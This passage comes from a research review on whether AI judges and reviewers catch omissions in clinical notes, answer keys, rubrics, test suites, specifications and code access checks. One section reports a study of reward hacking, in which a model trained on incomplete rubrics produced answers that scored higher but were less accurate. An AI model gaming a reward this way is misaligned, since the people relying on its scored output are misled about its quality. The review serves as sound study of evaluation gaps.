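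An omitted fact's importance seems to affect detection separately from whether the note keeps a trace of it. Both judges did worst on the 39 peripheral omissions, even though 29 of these left no trace, which should have made them easier to detect. A judge may have noticed some of these gaps and reasonably decided they didn't warrant a lower score. But that can't excuse the results on critical omissions. For example, the best GPT judge passed a note that left out the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic.

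The evidence that an omission is harder to notice when traces of the fact remain is weaker than the table suggests, because each row covers different facts. For 45 facts, Fox and colleagues made two versions of the note, one with more of the fact left in than the other. Within these pairs, the omission was flagged less often when more of the fact remained (p = 0.022), but this was one of 24 such comparisons, and the adjusted p-value was 0.54.

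### Limits of the experiment

The GPT judges had to answer without reasoning, in at most 1,024 tokens. Fox and colleagues chose these settings to match what companies can afford to run on every note. The results may underestimate what the same model could do, because a judge that can't write out its thinking has little chance to check a long consultation fact by fact. In later tests, reasoning improved results with some prompts but didn't close the gap between omissions and commissions.

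All the commissions came from an earlier version of the test set, but most of the omissions were new, so differences in how the researchers made them could have exaggerated the gap between the two kinds of error. When Fox and colleagues dropped the omissions that came from the earlier version, the gap for the best judge grew slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. The researchers could test this for commissions with MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts with errors labelled by physicians. They ran their best judge on 156 texts with an error and 144 without. Its paired discrimination was 0.827, lower than the 0.939 it reached on planted commissions but far above its 0.634 on planted omissions. It detected 51.3% of the faulty texts at a false-alarm rate of 10%. MEDEC has no transcripts, so the judge had to rely on medical knowledge alone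 to recognise a wrong statement, which may explain some of the drop.

No similar check exists for the omissions. MEDEC doesn't contain any, and Fox and colleagues found no suitable outside collection that didn't overlap with their own. A physician on their team reviewed parts of the test set, and an outside clinician tested the scale for grading importance, but no independent group has confirmed that clinicians would consider the missing facts documentation failures. The gap on critical omissions is large, so the judges probably weren't just using a more sensible standard, but some of the smaller omissions may be debatable.

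### Do judges and clinicians mean the same omissions?

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges could recognise incomplete answers to patients' medical questions. The judges had no transcript to consult, so they had to know what a safe answer should include. Three models served as judges, using scales and checklists of varying detail. The most capable was GPT-5 Mini.

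AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health in which clinicians had marked the omissions. They ranged from 0.50 to 0.66 on 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, a larger medical test. The HealthBench result is less direct, because clinicians wrote the criteria but GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer met them. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers in either collection, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, about as many as if they had chosen which to read at random.

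DeLucia and colleagues also compared the reasons that judges and clinicians gave. When both called an answer incomplete, they identified the same main omission in only 24.6% of cases, and in 30.2% their concerns were entirely different. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge instead flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia, which causes dangerously high blood pressure. The percentages are approximate because GPT-5 Mini did the matching, but the example shows that a judge can reach the correct verdict while missing the omission that concerned the clinician. Many of the judges in Fox's experiment returned only a score or a yes/no verdict, so some of their correct flags may also have been for the wrong reason.

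Clinicians don't always agree with each other either. Lin and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini rate the importance of every sentence in the records of 25 hospital stays. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked whether an AI-written summary covered the most important ones, and two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions for each stay. At least one clinician accepted 83 of the 250, but both accepted only 17. The clinicians had not treated these patients, and they saw a short model-written explanation with each suggestion, which may have influenced them. The study also didn't measure how many omissions the models missed, because the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per stay to find them.

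### A study that points the other way

Fox and colleagues cite another clinical experiment, run in three languages by Dahlberg and colleagues, in which a judge responded about half as strongly to deletions as to modifications. But *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) found that judges caught a larger share of omissions than of fabricated or false statements in mental-health chatbots' replies. On the researchers' own dataset, GPT-5 caught 71.8% of the omissions and 15.4% of the false statements.

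GPT-5 also flagged omissions far more readily than false statements. The published precision and accuracy imply that it wrongly flagged about 51% of the replies without omissions, compared with about 3% of those without false statements. Because these false-alarm rates differ so much, the detection rates can't show which kind of error it was better at recognising.

The results for GPT-4o mini on a public collection of 994 replies are harder to dismiss. It caught about 250 of the 511 omissions (49%) and wrongly flagged about 85 of the other 483 replies (18%). That is well above chance, and most of the GPT judges in Fox's experiment did not do comparably well on omissions. GPT-4o mini caught only about 4 of the 243 false statements, with one false alarm, but its threshold for reporting them was plainly much stricter, so it may not have been worse at recognising them.

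The kind of omission may explain this. In one of Hussain's examples, a user has thought about self-harm, and the chatbot suggests talking to a friend or relative but doesn't give a crisis line or mention emergency services. Any model trained on standard safety advice could predict those items without a transcript. A patient's clindamycin allergy is much less predictable, so a judge has to find it in the consultation before noticing that the note omits it.

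## Can AI models spot missing entries in answer keys, rubrics and test suites?

AI models can spot some missing entries in answer keys, but they are better at spotting wrong ones. The standards they write also often have gaps. A gap in a standard can do more damage than a gap in a single piece of work, because it affects every check that uses the standard. Models are much better at finding gaps when they can apply a simple rule step by step, but few rubrics or test suites can be derived from such a rule.

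### Judging one entry and listing them all

Chen and colleagues compared two tasks for a model, judging whether a single candidate belongs to a set and listing the whole set. They made 240 lists of 15 English words and paired each with one of four rules, such as "contains a double letter". The judging task might ask whether "coffee" has a double letter, while the listing task asks for every word on the list that has one.

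The table gives F1 scores. Qwen2.5 is a family of openly available models, and 3B means three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model | Judging single words | Writing the list | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.599 | 0.259 | 0.340 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.657 | 0.405 | 0.252 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.761 | 0.475 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.769 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.932 | 0.673 | 0.259 |
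| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 0.961 | 0.881 | 0.080 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.035 |

Larger Qwen models improved at both tasks, but the gap didn't close. Omissions only partly explain the low listing scores. In another run, the 7B model listed an average of 5.5 words when the correct answers averaged 4.9, but its F1 score was 0.417, so it must have added many wrong words as well as omitting right ones. Changing the answer format raised the 14B model's score from 0.396 when it wrote a list to 0.528 when it marked every word true or false, but this was still well below its score for judging words one at a time.

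The models did understand the rules. Chen and colleagues asked the three smaller Qwen models to write each rule as a short Python function and ran each function on the list. The functions scored between 0.978 and 0.999, even for the 3B model that had listed the words badly. But the prompt stated the rule in English, so the models only had to translate it into code.

Reasoning before answering worked almost as well, presumably because the models could check each word in turn. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 showed no reliable gap between the two tasks. When a simple rule exists and the list must be complete, it therefore helps to ask for the rule or let the model reason. No short function can produce every English word with a given meaning, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether reasoning helps with lists of that kind.

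### Reviewing an answer key

Chen and colleagues used 240 answer keys, each listing words with the same meaning from WordNet, a database of English words and their senses. Reviewers saw the keys intact, with two wrong entries added, or with two right entries removed, and could propose words to remove or add.

| Model | Wrong entries found | Missing entries found | Additions proposed per correct key |
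|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The largest model found more of the missing entries, but it also proposed an average of more than five additions to keys that needed none. Some of these may have been good suggestions, because WordNet lacks some genuine synonyms. For "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies", it lists only "archetype", "original" and "pilot". When the 14B model wrote its own key for this meaning, it left out "pilot" but included "prototype", which counted as an error.

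Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the review with GPT-5.1 and including the word lists. The reviewer saw the rule and all 15 words, so it could find a missing entry by scanning the list. In 114 keys of each kind, it found 94.3% of the wrong entries and 63.6% of the missing ones. But it also proposed removals from 64.0% of the correct keys and additions to 54.4% of them.

Subtracting these false alarms left 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones, though the 9 could be due to chance. For the synonym keys, the adjusted figures were 20 points for wrong entries and −27 for missing ones.

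The adjustment is rough. The reviewer had to name the right word to get credit for a missing entry, but any addition to a correct key seems to count as a false alarm. A reviewer that added a random word to every synonym key would score close to −100 points, not zero. Random removals would do better because the keys are short, so they would often hit a planted entry. The adjustment may therefore exaggerate the difference, but the unadjusted rates for the word lists are also higher for wrong entries than for missing ones. Chen and colleagues don't report a review with reasoning turned on, though reasoning might well have helped with rules this simple.

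### Answer keys in schools and in training

The same researchers ran a school assessment system with 43,227 scored questions. For fill-in-the-blank questions, AI models had to write a key listing every acceptable answer. The faults later found in these keys included 316 missing answers and 33 wrong ones.

This ratio is weak evidence because an AI judge sorted the faults. When the researchers reran the judge on fill-in questions it had marked as failing, it marked only 25% of them as failing again. The ratio also doesn't describe the keys as first written, because models reviewed them before use, and over successive rounds wrong entries became less common and missing ones more common.

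Faults in a key can also spread to other models through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded answers more likely. Chen and colleagues trained copies of the 3B model that differed only in the key used to decide rewards. One task was to name a number that fits a description, such as a number between 20 and 80 that is divisible by 3 or 5. Keys written by the 14B model contained 92.6% of the right answers. Models trained with these keys reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for models trained with complete keys. The difference was only 1.9 points, but it appeared in all six pairs of runs.

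On the synonym task, the AI-written keys contained only half of WordNet's answers, and scores were 18.5 points lower than with WordNet's key. This gap is less reliable because WordNet was also used to compute the final score. Omissions probably weren't its main cause. Before training, about a quarter of the answers the AI-written key rewarded were wrong according to WordNet, while only about 11% of the correct answers went unrewarded.

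### Missing criteria in rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading open-ended work. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write rubrics for 1,147 pairs of answers from the instructions alone. Five automatic methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and the one that recovered the most started from general criteria that people had chosen. Of the models' criteria, 54% to 76% matched nothing in the human rubrics, although some may have been sensible points that the people left out.

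In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to point this out and ask for the rate. The model overlooked the missing rate when writing its own rubric, which checks only the arithmetic, so the AI judge preferred an answer that assumed 3% to one that asked for the rate.

Seven models picked the answer that people preferred in 47% to 60% of pairs when using rubrics the models had generated, and in 73% to 85% when using human-written ones. Generating more rubrics or revising them did not close the gap. But Zhang and colleagues had selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary work.

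A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came closer to an expert's list in *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026). It received the documents for four due-diligence tasks, in which lawyers examine a business before a deal. Experts had written 58 to 73 criteria for each task. A single request recovered 78% of them on average, and a system that searched the documents in five ways recovered 87%. For example, one search went through the contract clauses, and another followed each company or person across documents. Adding a new kind of search raised recovery by 6 to 10 points, while generating more criteria with the existing searches added at most 1.5 points.

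The combined lists had between 336 and 478 criteria per task, far too many to use. When the researchers cut them to 60, only 35% of the expert criteria remained, though an ideal choice of 60 would have kept every expert criterion on the full lists. Their selection method favoured criteria that resembled others on the list, so it could easily drop an important one that appeared only once. With this model, choosing the right criteria was harder than thinking of them. However, the evidence comes from only four tasks, and the same model decided which criteria matched the experts'.

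Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, look for gaps in a rubric by having one model write an answer that meets every criterion. A second model, which isn't shown the rubric, then lists what the answer still lacks, and any relevant omission becomes a new criterion. This still depends on the second model noticing the omission. Their full method agreed with expert rubrics 9% better than the best alternative, but it has several other steps that could explain the gain.

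Incomplete rubrics can also distort training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score well on rubrics that mostly rewarded including particular content. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without them preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, faults the rubrics did little to penalise.

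Even a complete rubric won't help if the grader credits something the answer doesn't contain. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the grader used in training credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In about 35% of them, the grader treated something absent or unstated as present.

### Test suites that reject correct programs

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the results. Chen and colleagues had models write suites for 164 programming problems, then ran the suites on 1,560 correct solutions and 904 wrong ones. The Qwen models' suites rejected 94% to 98% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. When the same models judged the solutions directly, their F1 scores were between 0.74 and 0.90.

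Test suites therefore reject many correct solutions, usually because a test is wrong rather than because a test is missing. For example, one problem asks for a function that separates groups of brackets and doesn't mention malformed input. The 14B model's suite required an error for such input, so it rejected the problem's own reference solution. *Nexus* (2025) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4.1-nano, whose faulty tests mostly had sensible inputs but wrong expected results. These findings provide little evidence about how often models forget to test something.

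A test suite that rejects nearly every program will catch most faulty ones. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, therefore recommends reporting both how often a suite detects faults and how often it rejects acceptable programs.

When a model writes a test suite from existing code, the tests can treat the code's faults as correct behavior. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites research in which fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% when models generated tests from faulty code. Given an account-deletion function that lacks a permission check, a model might write tests that expect any user to be able to delete any account, and those tests would pass.

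On 80 of the programming problems, Claude Opus 4.8's test suites accepted 79% of correct solutions with reasoning, up from 49% without it. GPT-5.1's accepted 32% with reasoning, down from 39%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Filtering and repairing test suites

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues run each suite on a solution known to be correct and discard the suite if it rejects that solution. For the four Qwen models, this filter cut the share of correct solutions rejected from 58–81% to 1–5%, but only 20–39% of the suites passed it. The filter also worked poorly for a weaker model, Mistral 7B, because a quarter of the suites that passed accepted every solution, right or wrong.

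Many of the discarded suites are worth repairing. The repair keeps a suite's inputs and replaces each wrong expected result with what the known-correct solution returns. For the 14B model, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%. The repaired suites still caught 95% of the wrong solutions and rejected only 3.6% of the correct ones. Repair helped weaker models even more, giving Mistral 7B over ten times as many usable suites as the filter alone.

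These rejection rates are somewhat optimistic, because Qwen models wrote all the solutions in the pool. Repaired suites rejected between 7.5% and 16% of correct solutions from other model families, depending on which model wrote the suite. The larger problem is that both methods need a solution someone already trusts, which for new software is usually what the programmer is trying to write. A single hand-checked example is easier to get but makes a weaker filter.

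Neither method adds a test that the author forgot. A suite that never tries to delete another person's account would pass the filter. If the trusted solution didn't check permissions, repair could make a correct test wrong by changing its expected result from "refused" to "deleted".

### Specifications that leave out required behaviour

A formal specification states what a program must do, in terms precise enough for software to check a proof that the program does it. Unlike a test suite, the proof covers every allowed input, but it guarantees only what the specification states. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write specifications for 500 reported problems in real software projects. Three AI auditors then tried to find faults in each specification.

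Only 56% of the specifications passed, averaged over three verification systems. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of them, was covering only part of the behaviour needed to solve the problem. The next most common affected 13.1%. A fix often involves several functions, and a model may specify some correctly and leave out the rest. The resulting program can then have a valid proof without solving the problem.

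Writing a specification first didn't help the model fix the software. It solved 84% to 86% of the problems with its own specification and 85% without one. When Ma and colleagues gave it a correct specification, it solved 94% to 96%. Part of that gain came from learning which functions to change, but the model still scored about 7 points higher with a correct specification than with that information alone.

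The model's own specifications failed the audit for 92% of the problems it didn't solve and 51% of those it did. Gaps in the specifications may not have caused the failed fixes, since both are harder to write for difficult problems. The auditors were also language models, so they may have missed some gaps or counted behaviour as missing when the problem didn't require it.

Standards written by people have gaps too. The projects' own tests accepted the model's unaided fixes for 85% of the problems. An AI auditor then looked for inputs on which an accepted fix behaved differently from the official one. Excluding fixes for which it found such a difference lowered the share of problems with an accepted fix to 58%. Some of the differences may be harmless, but others are probably faults that the human-written tests missed.

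## Do AI code reviewers notice missing security checks?

AI code reviewers notice many missing security checks when someone points them to the right function and asks about access. An agent searching a whole application without further guidance finds few of them. Many of the warnings reviewers raise are also false. There is no good evidence that models overlook missing checks more often than flawed ones. In one small comparison, they did slightly better when there was no check at all.

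### How often programmers leave something out

Missing code is a common kind of software fault. *Field Studies on Resilience*, by Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues, describes a study of 668 faults in 12 open-source programs, including the Linux kernel and the text editor Vim. Developers had fixed the faults after release, and the researchers classified each one by reading the fix. In 64.2% of the faults, something was missing, such as a condition or a function call. In 33.1% something was wrong, and in 2.7% something was unnecessary. Among faults in checks, all or part of the check was missing in 113 cases, and the check was wrong in 53.

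These figures don't show how often programmers forget necessary code, because the study covered only faults that had got past testing. A wrong line will often make a test fail, while a forgotten check may cause no trouble for years, so missing code could be overrepresented. The proportions also varied between programs. Code was missing in 63 of the 93 Linux faults, but in only 34 of the 78 faults in the text editor Joe. None of the 12 programs was a web application, where permission checks matter most.

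More recent rankings put missing permission checks near the top. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks missing authorization fourth, up from ninth a year earlier. The list reflects the most severe and common weaknesses behind 39,080 published vulnerabilities, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) notes that "broken access control" has also topped the OWASP Top 10, a list of web security risks, since 2021. That term covers both missing permission checks and checks that enforce the wrong rule.

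Access-control flaws can do serious damage. In November 2025, one in OpenReview, a website that many machine-learning conferences use for peer review, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

### What a reviewer has to work out

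Suppose a website stores people's files and has these three functions:

```
function renameFile(request):
    user = loggedInUser(request)
    file = findFile(request.fileId)
    if file.owner != user.id:
        return "not allowed"
    file.name = request.newName
    save(file)

function deleteFile(request):
    user = loggedInUser(request)
    file = findFile(request.fileId)
    if file.owner != user.id:
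        return "not allowed"
    file.deleted = true
    save(file)

function restoreFile(request):
    user = loggedInUser(request)
    file = findFile(request.fileId)
    file.deleted = false
    save(file)
```

The third function never checks who owns the file, so anyone with an account can restore a file that somebody else deleted. The login doesn't prevent this, because it only confirms who the user is.

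A dangerous statement is easier to recognise. The line below puts text from the user straight into a database command, which lets an attacker type a command of their own where the program expects a file name:

```
database.run("SELECT * FROM files WHERE name = '" + request.name + "'")
```

This is called SQL injection, and it is a mistake in any application. Duarte and colleagues explain that a scanner can therefore look for it with a rule that somebody writes once for each programming language. To report `restoreFile`, a reviewer has to establish three facts about this particular application:

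1. Restoring a file is a sensitive operation. It looks harmless, but the owner may have deleted the file so that colleagues could no longer read it.
2. Only the owner may do it. In a shared workspace where any member can restore any file, the same code would be correct.
3. No other part of the application enforces the rule. For example, `findFile` might return only files that belong to the current user.

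A security check that exists in the code but never runs can mislead a reviewer. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes a model that tried to repair a memo application by writing an ownership check, but the flawed function never called it. A reviewer who searched the code for an ownership check would find one and might approve the repair.

### Rules that hold in every program

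Some missing code breaks a rule that applies to every program, such as releasing memory after using it or closing a file after opening it. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 265 known vulnerabilities of eight kinds. Two of those kinds consist of a missing release or a missing close.

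| Vulnerability | Cases | Found by Codex | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory never released | 50 | 68% | 80% |
| File or similar resource never closed | 50 | 78% | 90% |
| Memory used after its release | 25 | 40% | 36% |
| Empty pointer used | 35 | 63% | 46% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 49 | 76% | 90% |
| Script injected into a web page | 28 | 50% | 64% |
| Program code injected | 17 | 41% | 88% |
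| System command injected | 11 | 18% | 45% |

Codex found 73% of the missing releases and closes (the first two rows combined), compared with 56% of the other vulnerabilities. Claude Code found 85% and 65%. The other vulnerabilities can also involve missing code, since a program may use an empty pointer because the programmer forgot to check it. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models generally fail to notice missing code.

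In these cases, the line that reserves the memory gave both agents a clue, because reserved memory should later be released. They did worse when they didn't recognise the clue. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, a function reserved memory with the project's own command, `nlmsg_new`, then returned early without releasing it. Neither agent identified `nlmsg_new` as a command that reserves memory, so neither found the fault.

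Li and colleagues then told the agents which functions reserve and release memory in each project. Codex's detection rate for missing releases rose from 68% to 90%, and Claude Code's from 80% to 96%. The rate for CodeQL, a conventional scanner that applies fixed rules, rose from 6% to 56%. Much of the difficulty had been in knowing which functions each project uses to manage memory.

A memory release elsewhere in the code can also hide a missing one. Claude Code decided that a function in the image-editing program ImageMagick was safe because the function released some memory near its end, but an earlier line could make it return before that point.

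False alarms are harder to assess. On nine current C and C++ projects or parts of projects, Codex raised only 22 warnings, of which 9% were false, while Claude Code raised 54, of which 74% were false. But Codex also judged which warnings were true or false, which may have biased the results in its favour. People checked 621 of these judgments across all the tools and agreed with about 94%.

None of the eight kinds is a missing permission check. A line that restores a file doesn't imply a permission check the way opening a file implies closing it.

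### One function or a whole application

In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) tested models on rules that depend on the application. Their method, CREED, is a single prompt for asking a model what a function does, what its developer assumed, and whether each assumption is reasonable and when it would fail.

In one example, a function checks which site a payment belongs to and whether it is still pending, then cancels it. The model inferred that the developer thought a matching site was enough to authorize the cancellation. It judged this assumption unreasonable because one user of a site could then cancel another user's payment. The model found the missing ownership check by examining the assumption behind the site check.

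Liu and Böhme tested CREED on 50 functions with recently disclosed vulnerabilities, 40 of which depended on the meaning of the code rather than on memory errors. With CREED, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 39 of the 50 known flaws. The best alternative, which told the model to think like a security expert and let it reason first, explained 34. The five-case lead could be due to chance, but CREED also produced fewer findings to read, with 7.9 per known flaw explained, compared with 11.3 for the alternative.

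When run again on the repaired functions, CREED no longer reported the flaw in 33 of the 39 cases but still reported it in the other six.

Some of the extra findings were real flaws. Liu and Böhme read the first finding for each of the 50 vulnerable functions and judged 37 to be real, including 14 flaws they hadn't been looking for. Of the 13 false findings, 10 described a danger that another function already prevented. CREED analyzes one function at a time, so it can't detect checks in other functions.

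CREED also failed where the rule was a decision by the application's owners. One program let people share files if they had permission to share, but its policy was that anyone who couldn't download a file shouldn't be able to share it either. General security practice doesn't imply this rule, and CREED missed the flaw.

Yang and colleagues tested coding agents on 69 endpoints, which are functions that handle requests from outside. Each endpoint had two versions, one with an access-control flaw and one in which developers had fixed it. The agents could read the whole project, but the prompt named the endpoint and asked about access control. Claude Code, Codex and the researchers' own system, FLINT, all ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The percentages are averages over 35 projects.

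| Reviewer | Flawed versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
| Codex | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| The same model, shown only selected code | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| Semgrep (conventional scanner) | 17.1% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| CodeQL (conventional scanner) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Both agents found nearly all the flaws, about twice as many as the same model found when it saw only the endpoint and some related functions. The agents could look for checks in other files and run more searches, but the study doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages.

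Duarte and colleagues made the task more realistic by not naming an endpoint. They used 30 published access-control flaws from 25 projects. The applications had a median of 220 routes (addresses that an application responds to) and a maximum of 999. An agent given only the code and an instruction to look for such flaws found 3 of the 30, while CodeQL and Semgrep found none.

The researchers' system, ABSENTIA, found 19 with the same model. It first maps all the routes and the code behind them. For each route, an agent then lists what the code should guarantee and tries to construct a request that would break each guarantee. With `restoreFile`, the agent might write that only the owner may restore a file, then describe a request in which Ben restores Anna's file.

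The higher detection rate came from going through the routes one at a time. Listing the guarantees didn't help find more flaws, but it cut reports by a third. A second model confirmed only 51% of ABSENTIA's findings, so a developer would have to dismiss about one false report for every real one. For two of the 19 flaws, ABSENTIA also flagged the repaired code.

The contrast between 3 flaws in 30 and more than 90% suggests that much of the problem is deciding where to look. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different flaws and instructions. But the agents in Yang's study were told the location of the fault, which a developer who asks an agent to review an application can't provide.

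### Learning the rule from similar functions

A reader who sees `renameFile`, `deleteFile` and `restoreFile` together can guess that all three should check who owns the file, because two of them do. Researchers were inferring rules this way long before language models. Liu and Böhme trace the idea to 2001 work by Engler and colleagues, which used hand-written templates to infer what programmers believed and reported code that deviated from the pattern.

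FLINT includes a version of this comparison, but most of its analysis comes first. For each endpoint, a model lists the stored items that a request can select, what the code does to them, and any lines that restrict access. An ordinary program then tests whether each of those lines concerns both the current user and the selected item, whether a failed check stops the request, and whether the line always runs before the operation.

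If no restriction passes, FLINT reports the operation. The model can then cite another check, but the program has to verify that one too. This suits omissions because FLINT treats an operation as suspect until the program verifies that something in the code protects it, so nobody has to notice that a check is missing.

FLINT then compares endpoints that handle the same type of item. If at least two have a verified check stronger than the one in another endpoint, and that endpoint contains no sign of the stronger check, the model must identify which operation the check should protect. This step found a flaw in a plugin for the workplace chat program Mattermost. The functions for editing and deleting a comment checked that the user owned it, but the function for undeleting one did not. Mattermost has confirmed the report.

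In a test with 41 vulnerable endpoints, the comparison found only one that the earlier steps had missed. Both the comparison and the earlier steps missed another 20 vulnerabilities.

Similar functions can also share a fault. Yang and colleagues examined 37 of the most suspicious endpoints that were in the same files as known vulnerabilities, and found that the developer had repeated the known flaw in 24 of them. If `renameFile` and `deleteFile` had no ownership check either, comparing the three functions would not reveal that the check was missing.

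Yang and colleagues used FLINT to discover 112 new vulnerabilities in 44 popular applications, and confirmed each with a working attack. But FLINT also reports far too much for anyone to read in full. In five complete applications, it flagged 385 of 786 endpoints (49%). Of the 24 reports in its most reliable category, eight were real or plausible flaws, seven had little impact and nine were not flaws.

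The program also can't check whether an operation is protected if the model didn't list it. When the researchers switched to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it listed no operations for 22 of 141 endpoint versions, compared with 6 for the original model. The researchers had written their instructions with the smaller model, which may explain the difference.

### Missing checks compared with flawed ones

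Yang and colleagues also provide the most direct comparison of missing and flawed checks. They divided 75 of the vulnerabilities they had confirmed into those with a check that failed to protect the data and those with no check beyond the login. A reviewer got credit only for identifying the operation that an attacker could abuse.

| Reviewer | Flawed check (32 cases) | No check beyond the login (43 cases) |
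|---|---|---|
| FLINT | 56% | 63% |
| Claude Code | 38% | 51% |
| Codex | 47% | 58% |

All three did better when a check was missing than when it was flawed. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the cases came from the researchers' search with FLINT, which may have favoured flaws that FLINT finds easily. Still, the results don't support the view that missing checks are harder for reviewers to notice than flawed ones.

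A flawed check can reassure a reviewer. In one of these applications, a function checked whether the current user could delete an access token, a credential that lets programs log in. But it built the description of the token from the user's own details, so the check always passed and any user could delete anyone's token. When the researchers asked a model whether the code restricted the deletion, the model cited this check. The flaw is much harder to spot than the wrong symbol in the account-deletion example at the start.

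Many flaws are hard to classify as either a missing check or an incorrect one. Duarte and colleagues describe a function that shows an invoice to any logged-in user who supplies its number. They label the flaw "authorization incorrectly enforced" and also say that the required check is absent. Both descriptions are fair, since the function checks that the user is logged in but not that the user owns the invoice. Of Yang's 112 new vulnerabilities, 40 had no check, 41 had a check on the wrong item, and the rest had several other faults.

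No published study seems to have run the controlled test described earlier, which deletes the permission check from one copy of sound code and breaks it in another. AbsenceBench deleted lines from code changes, but it also showed models the original.

Yang and colleagues came close to testing this by altering 33 repaired endpoints so that the original attack worked again. The altered code required a weaker permission, checked the wrong person, or recorded a failure without stopping the request. Every reviewer gave an answer for 31 of the endpoints. Of those, Codex flagged 30, Claude Code flagged 27, and the same model given only selected code flagged 14. The researchers didn't prepare versions of the same endpoints with the whole check removed.

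### Can agents replace human reviewers?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents have made routine human review unnecessary because they can find defects, enforce style and explain changes at lower cost than people can. Monperrus also thinks that human review of AI-written code creates false confidence, because reviewers approve changes that look right and can't keep up with the volume.

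This position paper reports no new experiments, and its evidence doesn't separate missing code from incorrect code. Much of that evidence concerns SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real software. Monperrus cites scores above 70% by late 2025. But the agent is given a description of the problem, so a high score shows that it can repair a fault somebody else has noticed. Monperrus also cites research in which models wrote review comments about as good as those of trained reviewers, but that research didn't count omissions separately either.

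Some of Monperrus's argument doesn't fit the later results on access control. Monperrus says agents can trace data exhaustively through a program, but Duarte's unguided agent found only 3 of 30 flaws. Monperrus also calls agent reviews "deterministic", but when Yang and colleagues had their model analyse the same endpoints a second time, FLINT flagged 34 of the fixed versions instead of 21.

The criticism of human review is stronger. Monperrus cites work at Microsoft that concluded code reviews rarely catch deep logic errors. The comparisons by Li, Liu, Yang and Duarte don't include human reviewers, so they can't show that people would have found more missing checks. A tired developer who approves a 500-line change after a quick look may well do worse than an agent.

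Monperrus accepts that an agent may silently approve a faulty change, and that a model may overlook the same faults when reviewing code as when writing it. The paper proposes using several independent reviewers and requiring all of them to agree before a change goes through. That should help when one model fails to check ownership but another does. It won't help with the file-sharing policy that CREED missed, because the models can't apply a rule if none of them has information about it.

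The paper also keeps human review for security-critical code in regulated systems and for changes that depend on "requirements that no agent has been given access to". Many permission rules are requirements of this kind, so the disagreement over missing checks is narrower than the title suggests. A team could write down its rules and give them to the agent, but the agent would still have to apply them to every route.

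## Do AI reviewers notice gaps in research papers, safety arguments and work logs?

AI reviewers notice some gaps in all three kinds of work, but they often miss unstated assumptions and undisclosed steps. Few of the studies measure false alarms, and none makes a controlled comparison between omissions and other errors. The indirect evidence on how they compare is mixed for research papers, and there is hardly any for safety arguments and work logs.

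### Gaps in research papers

If an experiment is missing from a paper, the researchers may never have run it, or they may have run it and not reported it. A reviewer usually can't tell which, but should ask about it either way.

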